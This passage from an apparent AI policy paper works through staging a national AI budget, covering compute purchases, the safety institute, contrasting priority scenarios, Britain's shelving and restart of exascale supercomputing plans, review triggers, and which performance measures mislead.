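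The safety institute gets only US$2 million in the first year because it fills about one post a month. It averages 6 staff in the first year, 18 in the second, 30 in the third and close to 40 after that. Britain hired faster. In June 2023 its science ministry had one AI researcher, and within a year the AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical researchers. A government with similar backing from its prime minister could spend some of the later money sooner. Safety grants also grow slowly because universities have to find people for each project.

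Compute is staged for different reasons. Supercomputers age quickly, and nobody can say in the first year how many people will want to use one in the fourth. Renting 500 chips gives the government some evidence of demand before it signs its largest contract, and each later purchase can follow a year of real use. Britain expanded Cambridge's Dawn supercomputer this way. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a £36 million investment to make it six times as large.

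A delayed computer loses some of its value because computers are most useful when new. ARCHER2, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, opened 18 months late in 2021, after its advanced hardware and new software needed more testing than expected. It ranked 22nd in the world when it opened. According to the National Audit Office, it would have ranked 13th if it had opened on time, and it has since fallen to 88th. A buyer of 500 chips at a time can reduce the risk of such delays by choosing a design that other centres already run.

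Power can't be bought in the same small steps, because a new grid connection can take several years. Edinburgh can switch on ARCHER2's successor in 2027 only because the university had already paid for a 30-megawatt connection. Without enough power in place, a project can face a long delay, as the headline of Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) shows. Cooling and wiring also take up about 70% of the Edinburgh building, according to the university's supercomputing centre, EPCC (2026). The example's 2,500 chips would draw about 3.5 megawatts, and newer designs will probably need more, so the site should have room for at least twice that from the start.

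Staging the purchase means that no job can use more than 1,000 chips in the machine's first year, and that officials have to run four purchases instead of one. Sponsors also dislike staging because it gives them less certainty. The auditors found that British research councils had little reason to propose phased projects, because each wanted its whole project approved while money was available. UKRI set the maximum budget for the John Innes Centre, a plant-science laboratory, in 2020, before the design was mature. The grant has since risen from £318 million to £368 million, and the laboratory will do less than planned.

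The budget also creates replacement costs in later years, about US$30 million a year for a machine of 2,000 chips. The finance ministry should see this figure before it approves the first purchase.

### Growth first, or severe risk first

A government that mainly wants economic growth would divide the same US$500 million differently, and so would one that mainly fears a catastrophe.

| US$m | Balanced | Growth first | Severe risk first |
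|---|---|---|---|
| Site, first 1,000 chips, rental and running costs | 113 | 113 | 113 |
| Later chips and their power | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| Vouchers | 20 | 35 | 0 |
| Firms | 150 | 175 | 50 |
| Safety institute | 35 | 20 | 60 |
| Safety grants | 35 | 10 | 110 |
| Measurement | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reserve | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The growth-first government cuts safety to its smallest useful size and puts the US$40 million into firms and vouchers. It doesn't buy more chips because a country without a frontier company has few firms that train large models, and a voucher better suits a firm that runs a model for its customers around the clock. More chips would also raise replacement costs. The government keeps the 20-person institute because the country's hospitals and banks will buy foreign models regardless, and someone at home should be able to test them.

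The government that puts severe risk first spends 34% on safety, about the share that Bengio and colleagues proposed for research budgets. Firms get only the grants already signed and the minimum programme. The institute grows to 60 people, which means hiring two a month and paying more than other departments would like. The country's own universities may not have enough good projects, so about half of the US$110 million in grants could go through international funds if other countries contribute too. The chips stay in the budget, but safety researchers get 40% of the hours on them instead of 10%.

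Only US$160 million differs between the two extremes. The other US$340 million is the same because both governments must keep the same promises and meet the same minimum sizes. Arguments about priorities therefore matter less in this budget than in one of US$5 billion, where the minimum sizes would take up a small share.

### What to drop with US$50 million

With a tenth of the money, or US$10 million a year, the government would have to drop the supercomputer. A 1,000-chip machine would cost the whole budget, not counting electricity. The government would also drop share purchases, vouchers and the small first grants, because each would be too small to make a measurable or meaningful difference. The example assumes that this government has no earlier commitments.

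A reasonable division would be:

- US$18 million for safety: a 15-person institute that builds its own tests in one field, and seven university grants
- US$15 million for rented compute, or a share of a neighbour's machine
- US$10 million for 100 published trials in ordinary firms
- US$2 million for measurement
- US$5 million for the reserve

The compute money is enough to rent about 125 H100 chips continuously for five years, which would let universities adapt existing models and train small ones. Safety's share rises to 36% because a competent test team costs roughly the same in a small country as in a large one, while rented compute can shrink to almost any size. The higher share need not mean that this government cares more about safety than the others do. Ministers who find 36% too much could keep six people to read other institutes' results and run those institutes' tests. That would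 save about US$10 million, but the country would give up its own tests.

### Britain's £1.3 billion stop and restart

In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing plans. According to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*, £800 million of this was for an exascale supercomputer in Edinburgh, which would make a billion billion calculations a second, and £500 million was for the AI Research Resource. The science ministry said that the previous government had promised the money but never allocated it. The Conservatives replied that the ministry had been heading for an underspend that year. Both may be right, because spare money in one year doesn't pay for a machine that takes several years to build and run.

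The government cancelled AI funding that ministers had announced but nobody had yet authorised. It kept the £300 million already in place for the AI Research Resource, as City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite* reported. The University of Edinburgh had relied on the announcement and spent £31 million on a building. Partners in a national programme would be wise to ask for the allocation letter before they begin construction.

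Ten months later the government reversed much of the decision. The UK government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment* promised up to £750 million for a new Edinburgh machine, as well as an extra £1 billion for AI compute. The restart has been slow:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The government shelves the exascale machine |
| June 2025 | It promises up to £750 million for a new one |
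| October 2025 | UKRI tells suppliers that a tender is coming |
| July 2026 | The tender opens |
| November 2026 | ARCHER2 closes |
| Early 2027 | EPCC expects to announce the winner |
| December 2027 | The new machine is due to be switched on |
| Early 2028 | Researchers get access |

Nobody has published a full cost of the stop and restart. The saving was probably small, since the new budget of £750 million is close to the original £800 million, though the new budget also covers contingency and five years of running costs. A government-commissioned review in 2023 recommended an exascale machine by 2026, but Britain's new machine will arrive in 2028 and will reach exascale speed only in the best case.

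The cancellation explains only part of this delay. The National Audit Office found that reviews had been recommending a much more powerful system since 2020, and 13 months passed between the new promise and the opening of the tender. *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* (Coveney and Highfield, 2024) criticises the whole pattern of policy, and the dates support this criticism. The wait did help in one way, because researchers have used the time to adapt many common programs to the type of chip the new machine will use, according to EPCC's director, Mark Parsons.

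The gap between the two machines will hurt researchers most. ARCHER2 will have been closed for at least 13 months when its successor is switched on, and Parsons calls that decision inexplicable. UKRI is funding some smaller computers to fill the gap, but when the ARCHER2 team wrote its advice to users, UKRI had confirmed six and had not published how to apply for them. At least two were offering no access. NERC, the council that funds environmental research, tells applicants who want commercial computing instead to include its full cost in their bids (*Applying to use high performance computing services*). Larger grants will therefore offset some of the saving on machines.

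In the US$500 million budget, a 13-month gap between closing one machine and opening the next would lose about 6.6 million accelerator-hours at 70% utilisation. Renting those hours would cost US$18 million. The government can avoid most of this loss by tying each old machine's closing date to the opening date of its replacement, and by starting to plan the replacement in year three or four.

### When to move money

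A budget needs fixed dates on which someone has to decide whether each line continues. The example has a short review every year, a full one at the end of year three, and another in the middle of year five to inform the next budget. Officials should write down in advance what would make them move money, because by the time a programme disappoints, its staff, its users and the minister who launched it will probably defend it.

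| Signal | When to check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting jobs would fill fewer than 220 extra chips | Before each purchase of 500 chips | Skip the purchase and rent for busy periods |
| Utilisation is below 44% | From the machine's second year | Buy no more chips until it recovers |
| A funding body has paid researchers less than 60% of the planned amount | Every year | Hold back its next instalment |
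| Private investors put in less than half of a funding round | Every round | Don't buy shares |
| Firms that narrowly won grants do no better than firms that narrowly lost | Year four | Close the scheme to new applicants |
| A model completes a task on an agreed list of dangerous ones, and a second institute confirms it | At any time | Release US$15 million within a month |

Owning chips costs the same as renting them on demand when the owned chips are busy 44% of the time. Applying this threshold to the whole machine would justify too many purchases. For example, a 1,000-chip machine that is 60% full exceeds this threshold, but 500 more chips would stand idle. The new chips themselves have to be busy 44% of the time, which takes enough waiting work to fill 220 of them.

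An actual queue for compute is a better guide to demand than a forecast. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports a consultants' forecast that demand for AI compute will grow from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. If all of that demand were British, meeting it with H100s would take about five times as much electricity as the UK now uses. Chips will become more efficient, but a ministry still should not use a forecast like this to decide how much compute to buy.

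The trigger for dangerous abilities needs the most care, because the plan already assumes rapid progress. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated in 2025 that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. At that rate it nearly triples between yearly reviews and grows about 180-fold over the five years, so a trigger that responds to any sharp rise would go off every year. A short list of specific tasks, such as taking over a copy of the control system of the country's power grid, is more useful. An agreed plan for the US$15 million, with contractors and model access arranged beforehand, is also useful. That sum is half of the reserve for surprises, and ministers would decide on the rest. UKRI similarly lets a project spend half of its contingency money and requires approval for the other half.

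Triggers can also do harm. If the supercomputer's operator knows that the limit is 44%, it can fill idle chips with pointless jobs to reach it, so an outsider should check what jobs it ran. Money that officials take from one line should go to the reserve. If it goes back to the finance ministry, every programme has a reason to hide its underspending.

The most expensive mistake is to review a project too late. UKRI approved an upgrade to a research aircraft in 2021 based on a business case that called it "very low risk", although nobody had done detailed feasibility studies. In February 2026, after £46 million of the £49 million budget had been spent, UKRI decided to stop funding the aircraft, and it will not fly again. The decision may well have been right, since running the plane would have meant cuts to other research. But UKRI could have reached it at a fraction of the cost by reviewing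 the project after feasibility studies. The National Audit Office recommends staged funding, in which a project gets its next instalment only after such a review.

### Measures that help and measures that mislead

The first evaluation of Britain's AI Research Resource shows how hard it is to measure even a programme that is going well. The consultants said it was set up with "remarkable" speed. Salmon reports that 43 universities ran 414 projects on the two machines, that most users thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and that about two-fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services.

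These answers are encouraging, but they come from people who received free computing and may want more. A student's afternoon of tests and a year's work on a new drug each count as one of the 414 projects. None of the figures measures what the users would have done without the machines. The operator could find out by comparing applicants who narrowly won computing time with those who narrowly missed out, as Howell did for grants.

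A companion study estimates the return on Britain's AI compute spending at £6 for every £1. Even if that is right, it is an average and a poor guide to what the next £1 would return. The National Audit Office found that people who choose between research facilities don't rely mainly on such ratios, because the benefits of a single project are so hard to predict.

World rankings also mislead. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th and Dawn from 92nd to 117th because other countries built faster machines. A minister who wants to stay in the top ten has to keep buying new machines, whether or not anyone in the country needs the extra computing time.

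| Line | Better measure | Misleading measure |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Hours of useful work, waiting times, and projects that could not have run elsewhere | World ranking, number of projects |
| Firms | The difference between narrow winners and narrow losers | Jobs "supported", private money "unlocked" |
| Safety institute | Decisions that its tests changed, faults that companies fixed, days from a model's release to a usable result | Number of reports, models tested or meetings attended |
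| Safety grants | Methods that other teams use, researchers still in the field two years later | Money committed |

The safety institute is the hardest to judge. Even counting the decisions it changed is an imperfect measure, because a test that finds nothing wrong may be useful without changing any decision. The government could ask the institute to record, before each test, what it expects to find and what ministers would do under each result. After three years, an outside reviewer could check how often the results differed from what the institute expected and whether ministers did what they had said they would.
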